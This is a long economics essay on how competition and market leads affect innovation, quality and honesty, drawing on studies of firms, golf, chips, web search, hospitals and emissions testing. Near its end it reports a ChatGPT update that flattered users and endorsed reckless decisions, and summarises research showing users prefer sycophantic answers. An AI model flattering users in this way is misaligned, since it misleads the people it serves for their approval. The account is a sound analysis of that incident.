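The best-known evidence on effort comes from Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005). *Competition and Innovation* predicts that tough competition affects firms differently depending on their position. When two firms are level, competing hard leaves both with very little profit, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A firm that is behind would earn just as little by catching up, so tougher competition gives it less reason to try.

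They tested this on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted each industry's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by how small the firms' profit margins were. Patenting rose as margins narrowed to about 5 per cent of sales and fell as they narrowed further, a pattern economists call the inverted U.

Innovation can change how competitive an industry is, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition that came from privatisation, the European single market and orders by Britain's competition authority, and found the same shape in the relationship between competition and innovation.

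They measured the gap between firms by how far the average firm's productivity fell short of the best firm's in its industry. Industries with small gaps produced more patents at every level of competition. This is consistent with wide gaps discouraging firms, though industries with small gaps may differ in other ways too. The finding also provides little evidence about leaders. In the model behind the study, a leader never innovates because the follower would automatically copy its previous step and the leader would gain nothing.

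Later studies disagree about whether the relationship between competition and innovation is an inverted U. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) lists support for the inverted U from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France. But American data show innovation falling as competition increases, and Spanish data show it rising. One explanation, proposed in the American study, is that British firms may be more evenly matched than American ones. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that competition more often increases innovation than reduces it. Griffith also co-wrote the original study, so this assessment is not entirely independent.

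Laboratory experiments can put people ahead or behind at random. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2014), Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues paired 86 people, mostly students in Zurich, in a game with real money. In each round, the player ahead received 200 points and the player behind received nothing. Players who were level either split the 200 points or, under full competition, received nothing. Players could pay for a better chance of moving up a step, at a cost that rose steeply. Some pairs could expect a long game and others a very short one.

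Under full competition, players who were level invested 35 per cent more in long games and 28 per cent more in short ones. Players who were behind invested 20 per cent less in long games and 42 per cent less in short ones. The smaller fall in long games makes sense, because a player who draws level early still has time to take the lead and profit from it.

When level players split the points, players one step behind invested about as much as level players did. In the long games, both invested enough for roughly a 30 per cent chance of success. Being behind evidently did not discourage players by itself, but they invested less when catching up would bring no reward. No player could be more than one step behind, so the experiment can't show what happens when the gap is wide.

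The same researchers had another 118 people play for 50 rounds, with every pair starting level. Under full competition, the pairs were level less of the time, but the more advanced player in each pair finished at an average of 13.5 steps instead of 11.7. Fierce competition can therefore create a gap between players who start level, because each tries so hard to get ahead.

### Golfers against Tiger Woods

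The gap was much wider in professional golf, where Tiger Woods ended 2007 with more than twice as many world ranking points as his nearest rival. Jennifer Brown, then an economist at Northwestern University, compared how the same golfers scored on the same courses when Woods played and when he didn't. An early version of her study, described in Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), used tournaments from 1999 to 2006 and found that golfers scored about 0.8 strokes worse over four rounds when Woods played. The difference was nearly one stroke among the better players, who qualified automatically for every tournament.

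Brown concluded that these players were trying less hard, for example by practising less or spending less time studying the course. Lesser players, who had no realistic chance of winning, scored about the same with or without Woods. The effect also disappeared when Woods was in a slump. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) reports that *Quitters Never Win*, Brown's 2011 version, used data up to 2010 and again put the effect at nearly a full stroke. The effect was strongest among top-ranked players.

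Later work has made this result look fragile. Woods tended to choose difficult tournaments, so most of the raw difference in scores with and without him has nothing to do with effort. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, found that top-ranked players averaged 7.6 strokes under par without Woods and 1.6 under par with him. A researcher has to attribute about five of those six strokes to the course, weather and other conditions before finding an effect of less than one stroke. A small error in that adjustment could easily create the effect or hide it.

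Golfers in a tournament also play in the same wind and to the same hole positions. If the holes are in awkward places one week, a hundred golfers may score badly together, and treating their scores as independent makes the result look too certain. In 2014 Connolly and Rendleman showed that Brown's finding did not hold when they allowed for this, or when they added tournaments that Brown had left out. Brown had reported similar results under other ways of grouping the scores.

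Babington and colleagues got estimates close to Brown's when they repeated the study, but could not rule out that Woods made no difference. They then looked for the same effect in women's golf, where Annika Sörenstam dominated, and in alpine skiing, where Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn did. Again they found no reliable sign that top competitors did worse against a star. They also found weak evidence that lower-ranked women skied faster when Vonn was racing.

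These athletes may have kept trying because second place pays well. On the men's golf tour the winner gets 18 per cent of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8 per cent, so a golfer with no hope of beating Woods still has good reason to try to beat everyone else. Markets sometimes offer a similar reward, as the fracture clinics do for the makers of ordinary scanners. But competing for those clinics doesn't necessarily make the firms try to close the gap with Keller.

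### Intel and the chips people already owned

So far the leader has slackened only because its rivals did. But there is a good argument that a leader with no rivals at all might try harder. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) provides the best evidence. It studied the processors in personal computers from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD together sold about 95 per cent of them and Intel was usually ahead.

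Processors don't wear out in any way that matters to their owners, so Intel had to compete with the chips it had already sold. By 2004, 82 per cent of computer purchases replaced an older machine, and people typically upgraded after a little more than three years. If Intel's new chips were no better than the old ones, most of its customers could keep the computers they had.

To estimate AMD's effect on innovation, Goettler and Gordon built a model in which buyers decide each quarter whether to upgrade, and Intel and AMD set their prices and research spending. They fitted the model to the prices, market shares, research budgets and chip speeds of the period, then ran it without AMD. The chance that the best available chip improved by a fifth in a given quarter rose from 59.9 to 62.4 per cent, which made innovation 4.2 per cent faster.

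Without AMD, Intel could charge about 50 per cent more. The higher margins would make each round of upgrades more valuable, so Intel would spend twice as much on research. Buyers would still be worse off by about $12 billion a year, because higher prices would cost them more than the extra progress was worth to them.

Goettler and Gordon also simulated a market in which Intel faced an equal rival. Innovation was slower than when Intel faced AMD or had no rival, because intense price competition left little profit to pay for research. But prices were the lowest of the three cases, and buyers were slightly better off than with AMD.

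The result is worse when the gap is wide. In the main model, the two firms stay fairly close because a follower can learn from the leader's advances. When Goettler and Gordon removed that advantage, two equal firms at first competed fiercely, which was very good for buyers. Eventually one fell behind. It stopped trying altogether once the leader's chip was about three and a half times as good as its own, and the leader then eased off as well.

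Over the whole period, innovation was about 30 per cent slower than under a monopoly. The defeated firm was still selling its old product, which limited the leader's prices and so its profit from innovating, but it no longer threatened to overtake, so the leader had no need to hurry.

Nobody has observed the chip industry without AMD, so the 4.2 per cent comes entirely from the model. In the model, two firms would innovate faster than one if buyers cared more about quality and less about price, if many more of them were buying their first computer, or if the follower could learn only about a third as much from the leader as in the main version. Four per cent is small enough that I would treat the result as evidence that a rival made little difference to the pace of innovation in this industry but a large difference to prices.

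### When the customer owns nothing

Someone who pays monthly for a service such as a chatbot loses access when they stop paying, so the provider, unlike Intel, doesn't have to compete with its own past sales.

Suppose a machine is worth 10 a month to its user and an improved one would be worth 12. Whether the maker sells its machines or rents them out, it can charge the equivalent of an extra 2 a month for the improvement, so a firm that cared only about profit would have the same reason to make it in both cases. But a maker that has already sold its machines gets no more money from those customers until it has something better to sell, while one that rents them out keeps collecting 10 a month even if it doesn't improve them.

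Goettler and Gordon let the chips in their model wear out. Faster wear reduced innovation, because customers would buy replacements even if chips hadn't improved. The reduction was larger with two equal firms than with one, so a short product life doesn't necessarily mean that a rival speeds up innovation. But buyers lost more from having only one seller when chips wore out quickly. If that carries over to services, a rival matters more for keeping prices down when customers don't own the product.

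A service provider faces something like Intel's pressure when its customers keep the benefit of what they bought earlier. A consultant who has taught a client's staff to do the accounts needs something new to sell that client next year. A software company that used to sell permanent licences has to persuade its old customers that a subscription is better than the program they already have. A provider may also have to improve if it has borrowed heavily and its present fees won't cover the repayments. Without such pressures, a provider can neglect its service for a long time before its income falls.

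### The quiet life

In 1935 the economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Managers without competitors may prefer an easy job to the last bit of profit, and put off closing a wasteful department or replacing an old product. Such delays are easy at a firm that collects fees every month whether or not its managers make these changes.

Shareholders want managers to work hard, but they cannot see everything that managers do. Competition helps because a badly run firm may go bankrupt, and its managers would then lose their jobs. But Griffith and Van Reenen point out that competition can also reduce the incentive to work hard. In a competitive market, extra effort wins more customers, but each customer brings in less profit, so the effort may be worth less overall.

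The direct evidence is limited and mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen cite one study that found that innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. Another study, of American cartels that the government prosecuted, found that their members innovated more while the cartel lasted than after it ended, apparently because they had more money for research.

Schumpeter thought that a businessman alone in his field would still feel threatened, and so would have little chance of a quiet life. The earlier cost example, where buyers want 100 − p units, shows how much difference a threat can make. A lone firm with a cost of 60 charges 80 and earns 400 a year. If an invention cut its cost to 50, it would charge 75 and earn 625, a gain of 225 a year. A firm with several equal rivals earns nothing now and would earn 400 with the invention, so it has more to gain.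 Economists credit this idea to Arrow and call it the replacement effect, because the lone firm would partly be replacing profits it already has.

Now suppose that an outsider will get the invention if the lone firm doesn't. With it, the outsider would charge just under 60 and take every customer, leaving the lone firm with no profit. The invention is then worth 625 to the lone firm but only 400 to the outsider. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. It implies that a lone firm under threat may try harder than the newcomer, unless the invention is drastic, in which case both value it equally.

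Some British evidence fits this. In the 1990s Griffith, Van Reenen and Richard Blundell used a list of more than 4,000 important innovations made in Britain since the Second World War, and found that industries facing more competition innovated more, but that within an industry the firms with larger market shares innovated more. An innovation also raised a firm's stock market value by more if the firm already had a large market share, as one would expect if part of the benefit came from keeping rivals out.

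However, a firm can have a large market share without a large lead, and Gilbert and Newbery's argument holds only if an outsider could produce the invention. If every follower has given up, the leader can expect that no one else will produce the invention first, however long the leader waits, so producing it is again worth only 225 a year.

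## Why some leads last and others are overturned

Whether a follower gives up depends on how long it expects the leader to stay ahead. Some leaders have kept their position for decades, and others lost theirs within a few years of seeming unbeatable. A follower can't tell which kind of leader it faces from a large market share, partly because in some markets a tiny advantage brings in nearly all the sales.

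### How a slight edge takes the market

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why a few performers earn much more than others who are nearly as good. A slightly better barber can cut perhaps twenty people's hair a day, so most of the town still goes to other barbers. But a singer can sell a recording to ten million people with little more effort than to ten thousand, and few listeners want the second-best recording at the same price. In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), Robert Frank and Philip Cook found the same pattern in publishing, law, sport and much of business, where people are paid for being better than their competitors, even if only slightly.

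Suppose drivers choose between two free navigation apps, one worth $10.10 a month to the average driver and the other worth $10. Drivers also differ in taste, for instance over the voice that reads out directions. Their tastes are spread evenly from 12 cents a month in favour of one app to 12 cents in favour of the other. A driver picks the worse app only if they prefer its style by more than 10 cents, so about 8 per cent choose it and 92 per cent choose the leader. If tastes ranged up to a dollar either way, the leader would get only 55 per cent.

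The lead is 1 per cent in both versions, so the leader's share mostly reflects how similar the drivers' tastes are. If the leader added advertisements that every driver would pay 20 cents a month to avoid, its share would fall from 92 to 8 per cent where tastes are similar, but only from 55 to 45 per cent where they vary widely. A firm that has nearly the whole market but only a small lead can therefore be under more pressure than one in a market that looks evenly divided.

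A firm's dominance is weak evidence that it is much better than its rivals. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that the largest firms took a growing share of sales in most American industries between 1982 and 2012. They raise the possibility that these firms are only modestly more productive than their competitors. Customers who can easily compare prices online, for example, will respond to smaller differences than they used to.

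### What keeps a leader in place

The drivers in the example notice the advertisements and can switch apps at once, but real customers are often tied to a leader for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its product.

One such tie is the network effect, which makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Suppose someone has 20 friends on a messaging service and values being able to reach each of them at $1 a month. A new service has a better design, worth an extra $5 a month, but nobody uses it yet. Anyone who moves alone gains $5 and loses $20, so everyone stays, although they would all be better off if they moved together. The old service could get worse by nearly $15 a month before anyone left alone. Its position can also collapse quickly, because once eight of the friends have moved, the new service is worth $13 a month to this person and the old one only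 $12. People who can keep both services on their phones don't have to choose, so the network effect protects the leader much less.

Economies of scale protect a leader by lowering its cost per user. If a service costs 100 million a year to run however many people use it, a leader with 50 million users pays 2 for each of them and a follower with 5 million pays 20. Even if its product is just as good, the follower needs ten times as much revenue from each user to break even. Autor and colleagues give the example of Walmart, which invested in technology to track its stock and deliveries on a scale that smaller shops arguably could not have matched.

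A leader can also learn from its users. A search engine records which results people click on and can use this to improve its rankings, so the engine with the most users may improve fastest. A leader that stays ahead this way does so by making its product better, though it may have attracted its users for some other reason.

Switching costs protect a leader even if its product is worse. A company with ten years of records in one accounting program will put up with a lot before moving them to another. A new company has no records to move, so the leader still has to compete for its business.

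Default settings help a company win new customers, because many people keep whatever their device came with. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of $26 billion for Google's annual spending to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) argues that making a dominant platform the default for a large share of users usually harms consumers and discourages weaker competitors from entering or investing. Defaults that cover few users can encourage investment, particularly if a weaker competitor holds them.

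A leader can also buy young rivals before they become dangerous. Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012, when Instagram had only 13 employees. The leader can often outbid everyone else for the same reason that it may value an invention more than an outsider does.

Companies that stay ahead may still deserve some credit for it. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj point out that competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine, Meta's social network and Amazon's online store. The paper attributes these companies' success to network effects, but also to good execution and continuous innovation.

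### Why people stay with Google

Web search is a good market for distinguishing between these explanations. Google handles about 90 per cent of searches worldwide, yet anyone can switch to Microsoft's Bing immediately and for free. Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment in 2024 to find out why so few people do. They recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop, nearly all of them Google users, and 1,461 completed the study. Each installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used.

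Researchers asked some Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Bing's share of these users' searches rose only from 0.7 to 1.9 per cent. Most people evidently stay with Google because they think it is better, since they still chose it when switching took almost no effort.

Other Google users received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, and then chose again without payment. During those two weeks, Bing's share was 31 per cent in the $1 group, 64 per cent in the $10 group and 74 per cent in the $25 group. Many users must have been nearly indifferent if a dollar was enough to move them, but others strongly preferred Google.

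Of those who switched for $10, 33 per cent kept Bing when they chose again. In a later survey, 66 per cent of people who had chosen to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 per cent said they had got used to it.

To test inattention, the researchers offered another group $10 to switch to Bing for two days and did not prompt them to switch back. Among those who accepted, Bing's share was still 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. When asked why they had stayed, 38 per cent of those still using Bing said they wanted to, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

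Allcott and colleagues then used these results to estimate how the American desktop market would divide between Google and Bing if people chose differently.

| How people choose | Google's share |
|---|---|
| As they do now | 88.9 per cent |
| Attentively, but with their present beliefs about quality | 89.1 per cent |
| Knowing how good both are, but as inattentive as now | 79.7 per cent |
| Attentively and knowing how good both are | 75.8 per cent |

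Unfamiliarity with Bing accounts for about 9 percentage points of Google's share. Inattention alone accounts for none, because some people also use Bing by default and would switch to Google if they thought about it. But removing both unfamiliarity and inattention lowers Google's share by 13 points, because some people who would prefer Bing if they knew it would still not switch through inattention.

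The other 76 per cent comes from people who would choose Google even if they knew both products well. Some of that preference may be habit, and for many people it is mild. The researchers estimate that the median user of Chrome, Google's browser, would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. So a lead worth about $3 a fortnight to the median user is enough for Google to win three quarters of an informed market.

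A default can also make people use a product they like less. In the model, setting Bing as the default on every browser would give it half the market, but the average user would be worse off by $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back.

The data Google collects from its users seem to matter much less. From Bing's records, Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would raise the chance of a Bing user clicking on the top result from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. Sharing the data would leave Google's market share unchanged, partly because most people would not notice that Bing had improved. They regard this part of their work as more speculative than the rest. It also leaves out other advantages of scale, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more users.

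The most worrying result for market discipline is that people responded so little to a worse product. For about half of the Google users who were offered $10 to try Bing, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, putting the least relevant first. These users rated Bing's quality lower than those who saw the normal order, but Bing's share of their searches was only 3.4 percentage points lower. That difference could be due to chance, though the true effect could also be as large as 9 points. Google's internal experiments, which a US court cited when it ruled against the company in 2024, similarly suggested that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

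If this is right, competition does little to protect the quality of Google's results, even though most users have a free alternative they would find only slightly worse. A close rival restrains a leader only if customers know about the rival and notice when the leader's product gets worse.

The experiment has limits. Its participants were paid survey-takers, who may care more than most people about a few dollars. They were also younger and better educated than American adults in general. The study did not cover phones, where switching may be harder.

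### How long leaders last

Big companies now seem harder to displace than they were a generation ago. Of the 500 listed American companies with the largest sales in 2000, 66 per cent had also been in the top 500 five years earlier. By 2015 the share had risen to 82 per cent, according to Autor and colleagues. Half the companies would drop out in about eight years at the earlier rate, and in more than seventeen at the later one.

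These figures measure size, so they are only indirect evidence about leads. A company can fall from first to fourth in its industry and still be one of the 500 largest, or leave the list because another company buys it. It is also unclear whether the large firms stayed large by being better. Sales became concentrated fastest in industries where productivity and patenting were growing fastest, so it is unlikely that the leaders gained their position just by blocking competitors. But Autor and colleagues accept that a firm might win its position fairly and then use it to keep others out.

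Another possible reason is that followers now learn less from leaders. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates (2023) used a model of the American economy to compare possible causes of the decline in business dynamism (broadly, how readily new firms start and grow at the expense of old ones). They found that the most important cause was a slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to the rest. They also describe this process in the Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023). As less knowledge reaches the followers, the gap widens and the discouragement effect sets in.

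Researchers can use a model to rank only the causes they put into it, but there is some more direct evidence. Autor and colleagues measured how quickly later patents cite new ones, as a sign of how fast ideas spread. In industries where the share of citations arriving within five years was 10 points lower, market concentration rose by an extra 3.3 points. They also cite a study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal of 24 countries between 2001 and 2013, in which the most productive firms kept improving while the others fell further behind.

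### Leaders that fell

Microsoft's Internet Explorer came with Windows, so most people who bought a computer already had it, and many never looked for another browser. But Google's Chrome overtook it in January 2012. Foucart and Friedrichsen (2020), in *All-pay competition with captive consumers*, point out that Windows still ran on 82 per cent of computers at the time and that phones accounted for less than a tenth of browsing. Microsoft therefore lost to a direct rival, mostly on computers that ran its own operating system.

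Foucart and Friedrichsen model two firms that each have some captive customers, who notice the other firm's product only if it is exceptionally good. The firm with more captive customers invests less on average, because it keeps them even if it does nothing. A small improvement wins its rival only the customers who already compare products, but a large one could win everybody. A rival that can afford a large improvement may therefore try harder when the leader has many captive customers.

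Google could afford to build a product so good that people would hear about it anyway, but many rivals cannot. Foundem, a small price-comparison website, complained that Google showed people its own shopping service and hid competing ones. Foundem did not have the money to build a product that people would hear about without Google's help.

IBM lost its position to smaller and cheaper machines. In the 1960s and 1970s it sold most of the world's mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments used. Big companies such as General Electric and RCA tried to compete with it directly but gave up making mainframes around 1970. Minicomputers from firms such as Digital Equipment Corporation, and then personal computers, gradually took over much of the work that mainframes had done.

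IBM's personal computer, launched in 1981, sold very well. But to get it out quickly, IBM had bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both companies were free to supply others. Compaq and other firms soon worked out how to copy the rest. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993.

New technology can end a company's dominance without helping the customers who depend most on its old product. IBM lost its lead in computing as a whole, but no other mainframe maker ever took its place, so a bank that had built its systems around IBM mainframes still had no easy alternative.

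This also weakens the argument that a leader will treat customers well now because it expects to be overtaken later. Companies bought small computers because they were cheap and useful, and many would have done so no matter how well IBM had treated them. Such a threat gives a leader good reason to invest in new products, but less reason to lower its prices. It may even encourage the leader to charge as much as it can while customers still need it.

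Intel's decline involved both a new technology and a direct rival. Intel was usually ahead of AMD in the period Goettler and Gordon studied, which ended in 2004. It later declined to make the processor for the first iPhone, and nearly all smartphones came to use low-power chips based on designs from the British company Arm. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm that manufactures chips for other companies, made many of them. The phone business helped TSMC pay for better factories, and by about 2019 it could make more advanced chips than Intel, whose new manufacturing process was years late.

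AMD had sold its factories a decade earlier and could now have TSMC make its processors. AMD began to take customers from Intel in the market where it had trailed for years, and in 2020 Apple began replacing the Intel chips in its computers with its own. AMD had also improved its designs, so it might have gained ground anyway, but this would have been much harder without TSMC, which had grown in a market Intel had missed.

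### What it takes for a lead to erode

A follower can catch up only if it can learn what the leader knows or buy it from another company. Compaq could take an IBM computer apart and study it, and AMD could pay TSMC to make its chips without knowing how to run the factories.

Knowledge may not be enough if the follower also needs something the leader controls. Azoulay and colleagues take this point from the economist David Teece, who called such things complementary assets. A start-up might know how to build a good search engine and still be unable to get it onto people's phones.

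A follower also needs a source of money, because it may make losses for years while it tries to catch up. Google could pay for Chrome out of its advertising revenue, and phone buyers helped to pay for the factories that AMD later used. In both cases the money came from a market where the leader was weak, just as the fracture clinics' spending keeps Keller's rivals in business. A follower that sells only to the leader's customers may find it much harder to raise the money.

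Finally, the next technology must not favour the leader, or it may win back what its rivals have gained. Personal computers did not favour IBM, because people could buy them in a shop and use them without the sales staff and engineers who had made IBM strong in mainframes.

Search may turn out differently. Chatbots that answer questions directly looked as if they could replace search engines, but Google has added AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, to its own results page. In *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, Singh and Scott Morton (2025) describe how publishers had let Google copy their pages for its search index in return for readers, and they see AI Overviews as a decisive break with that arrangement. A publisher that still depends on Google for its readers is presumably in a poor position to refuse the change, which gives Google an advantage in the new technology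 that a newcomer would not have.

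## What buyers can judge, and what close competition rewards

A good alternative protects buyers only if they notice when a product gets worse. The search users who received Bing's results in reverse order kept using it nearly as much as those who saw the normal order, even though anyone can check a search result in seconds. Many products are much harder to judge, and for these, even competition between two equally matched sellers may do little to stop either from lowering quality.

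### Products that buyers cannot check

A shopper can see the colour of a coat before buying it, and can learn whether a soup tastes good by eating it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) that some qualities stay hidden even after the purchase. A patient recovers in the same way whether the appendix the surgeon removed was healthy or diseased. Goods with such hidden qualities are the credence goods mentioned earlier, so called because buyers have to take the seller's word for what they need and what they got.

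In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer describe three ways sellers can exploit customers who can't judge what they need. A garage can replace a gearbox that needed only a new seal, fit a seal when the whole gearbox is about to fail, or fit a seal and charge for a gearbox. In theory, competition can prevent all three if customers can see which repair they received. Suppose a seal costs the garage 20 to fit and a gearbox costs 60. A garage that charges 30 and 70 earns 10 either way, so it has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. If it charged 30 and 90, it would earn more from gearboxes, so customers who knew its costs would expect unnecessary replacements and go to a garage that earned the same on both repairs.

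Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested the theory in a 2011 laboratory experiment with 936 people, in which sellers knew whether each buyer had a big or a small problem but buyers did not. Competition between sellers lowered prices and led more people to buy, but the market worked no better overall unless sellers were liable for leaving a problem unsolved. Neither letting buyers see which treatment they had received nor letting sellers build a reputation helped much. The sellers all had the same costs and skills, so competition between equals was evidently not enough on its own to make the market work well.

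### Reputation as a bond

Buyers who later discover that a seller cheated them can refuse to deal with it again. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when this is enough to keep a seller honest in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Customers pay somewhat more than the product costs to make, and the seller keeps earning that margin only while they trust it, so it forfeits future profit if it cheats.

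Let *G* be what a seller gains by cheating a customer this year, *q* the chance that the customer finds out, *L* the yearly profit that the seller would then lose, and *r* the interest rate. Losing *L* every year from next year onwards costs the seller *L* ÷ *r* in today's money. It therefore stays honest as long as

*q* × *L* ÷ *r* ≥ *G*.

In Klein and Leffler's version, customers always find out about cheating and leave, so *q* is 1 and *L* is the whole profit. The table shows other cases, assuming cheating brings in 30 and the interest rate is 10 per cent.

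| Seller | Yearly profit per customer | Yearly profit lost if caught | Chance of being caught | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary margin | 10 | 10 | certain | 100 | no |
| Ordinary margin, cheating hard to spot | 10 | 10 | 1 in 5 | 20 | yes |
| Closely matched rivals, thin margin | 2 | 2 | certain | 20 | yes |
| Far ahead of its rivals | 50 | 5 | certain | 50 | no |
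| Far ahead, cheating hard to spot | 50 | 5 | 1 in 5 | 10 | yes |

In the third row, matched rivals are not enough for discipline. Every customer finds out and leaves, but competition has made each one worth so little that the seller would rather have the 30. If price competition pushed the price down to cost, there would be no bond. Klein and Leffler argue that buyers realise this and distrust a price that is too low, so the price of a product with hidden qualities stays above cost. Sellers then compete by spending money they can't recover, for instance on advertising or an expensive shop front, which also shows customers that they plan to stay in business.

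The leader in the fourth row has a much larger margin but would lose only a tenth of it. In the earlier quality example, the leader's product was worth 1,000 to a buyer, and the leader made a profit of 900. If buyers discovered a defect that reduced the product's value by 90, the leader would have to cut its price by 90 but would keep all its customers. Losing a tenth of a large profit can still deter a seller more than losing all of a small one, so a wide lead doesn't necessarily make a seller less honest, provided that customers find out about defects.

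If the seller understands the product far better than anyone else, buyers may not find out about its faults. When firms are closely matched, a rival's engineers can buy the product, run the same tests and advertise any fault they find. The makers of ordinary scanners can't do this to Keller, because their machines don't show small tumours and so can't show which ones a Keller scan missed. A hospital might learn of a missed tumour years later when the patient became ill, but it would struggle to tell whether Keller's latest software was to blame. This puts the leader in the last row of the table, where it is unlikely to be caught and would lose little if it were.

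Some failures are obvious to any buyer, such as a bridge collapse. Buyers can also pool their records. One hospital can't judge a scanner from a few odd cases, but a thousand hospitals might notice that patients with clear scans were dying of cancer.

### Hospitals and emissions tests

England's health service in the 1990s shows that the effects of competition depend on what buyers can see. Local health authorities bought treatment from hospitals that competed on price. The authorities could see waiting times, but nobody published each hospital's death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that hospitals facing more competition reduced their waiting times, but their death rates after heart attacks worsened relative to those of other hospitals.

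The government tried again in 2006, this time fixing the price of each treatment, letting patients choose between several hospitals and giving them more information about quality. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper compared hospitals with many nearby competitors to hospitals with few, before and after the change. Where the market was 10 per cent less concentrated, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by about 3 per cent, and hospitals did not spend more. Ambulance crews usually choose where heart attack patients go, so the fall in deaths probably reflects better care throughout the hospital.

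Competition therefore reduced deaths under one set of rules and seems to have increased them under another. The second reform fixed prices and improved information, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. When prices are fixed, hospitals have little to compete on except quality, but that helps only if patients or their doctors have some idea which hospitals are good.

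Fixed prices did not help with vehicle emissions tests, because most customers cared more about passing than about an accurate result. Many American drivers must have their car's exhaust tested at a private garage. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million such tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, which the researchers attribute to illegal leniency. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

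Market discipline worked well in emissions testing in the sense that drivers took their business away from garages that failed their cars. But most of the people who breathed the exhaust were not the garage's customers. A garage with no competitor within fifty miles could fail a dirty car and still expect its owner to return the next year.

### What ChatGPT's users rewarded

Chatbot users can tell at once whether they like an answer, but they often can't tell whether it is true or good for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was so flattering that users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing reckless decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

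OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had kept the model's flattery in check. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the model did well in its standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

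Users had rewarded the flattery in individual answers, then complained when it became ridiculous. The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI cared about its reputation, as a company with close rivals should. But a milder version might have lasted for years, because each user would have seen only a pleasant chatbot that often agreed with them.

Experiments suggest that users prefer flattering answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with AI models. Those who got flattering answers became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If most customers react this way, a company that makes its chatbot blunter will lose some of them to a rival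 that doesn't, and it will lose more if that rival is close behind.

### The case for a wide lead

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, argues in *Zero to One* (2014) that competition is bad for almost everyone involved. A restaurant with many similar neighbours has to cut every cost it can to survive, so the owner pays low wages and may put the family to work. Google had no serious rival in search, and Thiel thinks this left it free to care about its staff, its products and its effect on the world. On this view, only a company with monopoly profits can plan for the distant future or think about anything other than money.

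Some evidence suggests that firms under financial pressure cut back on things their customers can't see. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied the records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller ones.

Close rivalry can have a similar effect on a rich company. In 2011 Boeing learned that American Airlines, a loyal customer, was about to order a new fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. Boeing quickly decided to put larger engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new one. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software to compensate, which it left out of the pilots' manuals. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had been under tremendous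 financial pressure to compete with Airbus. Airlines could compare the two aircraft's prices and fuel consumption, but they could not easily check the software.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies this idea to AI in a model that has shaped much of the later debate. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at, say, 0.5.

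If the leader is ahead by 0.1 in capability and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning this way is worth nearly 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.25, a 50 per cent chance of something it values at 0.5. The follower therefore cuts its safety, and the leader has to do the same to stay in front.

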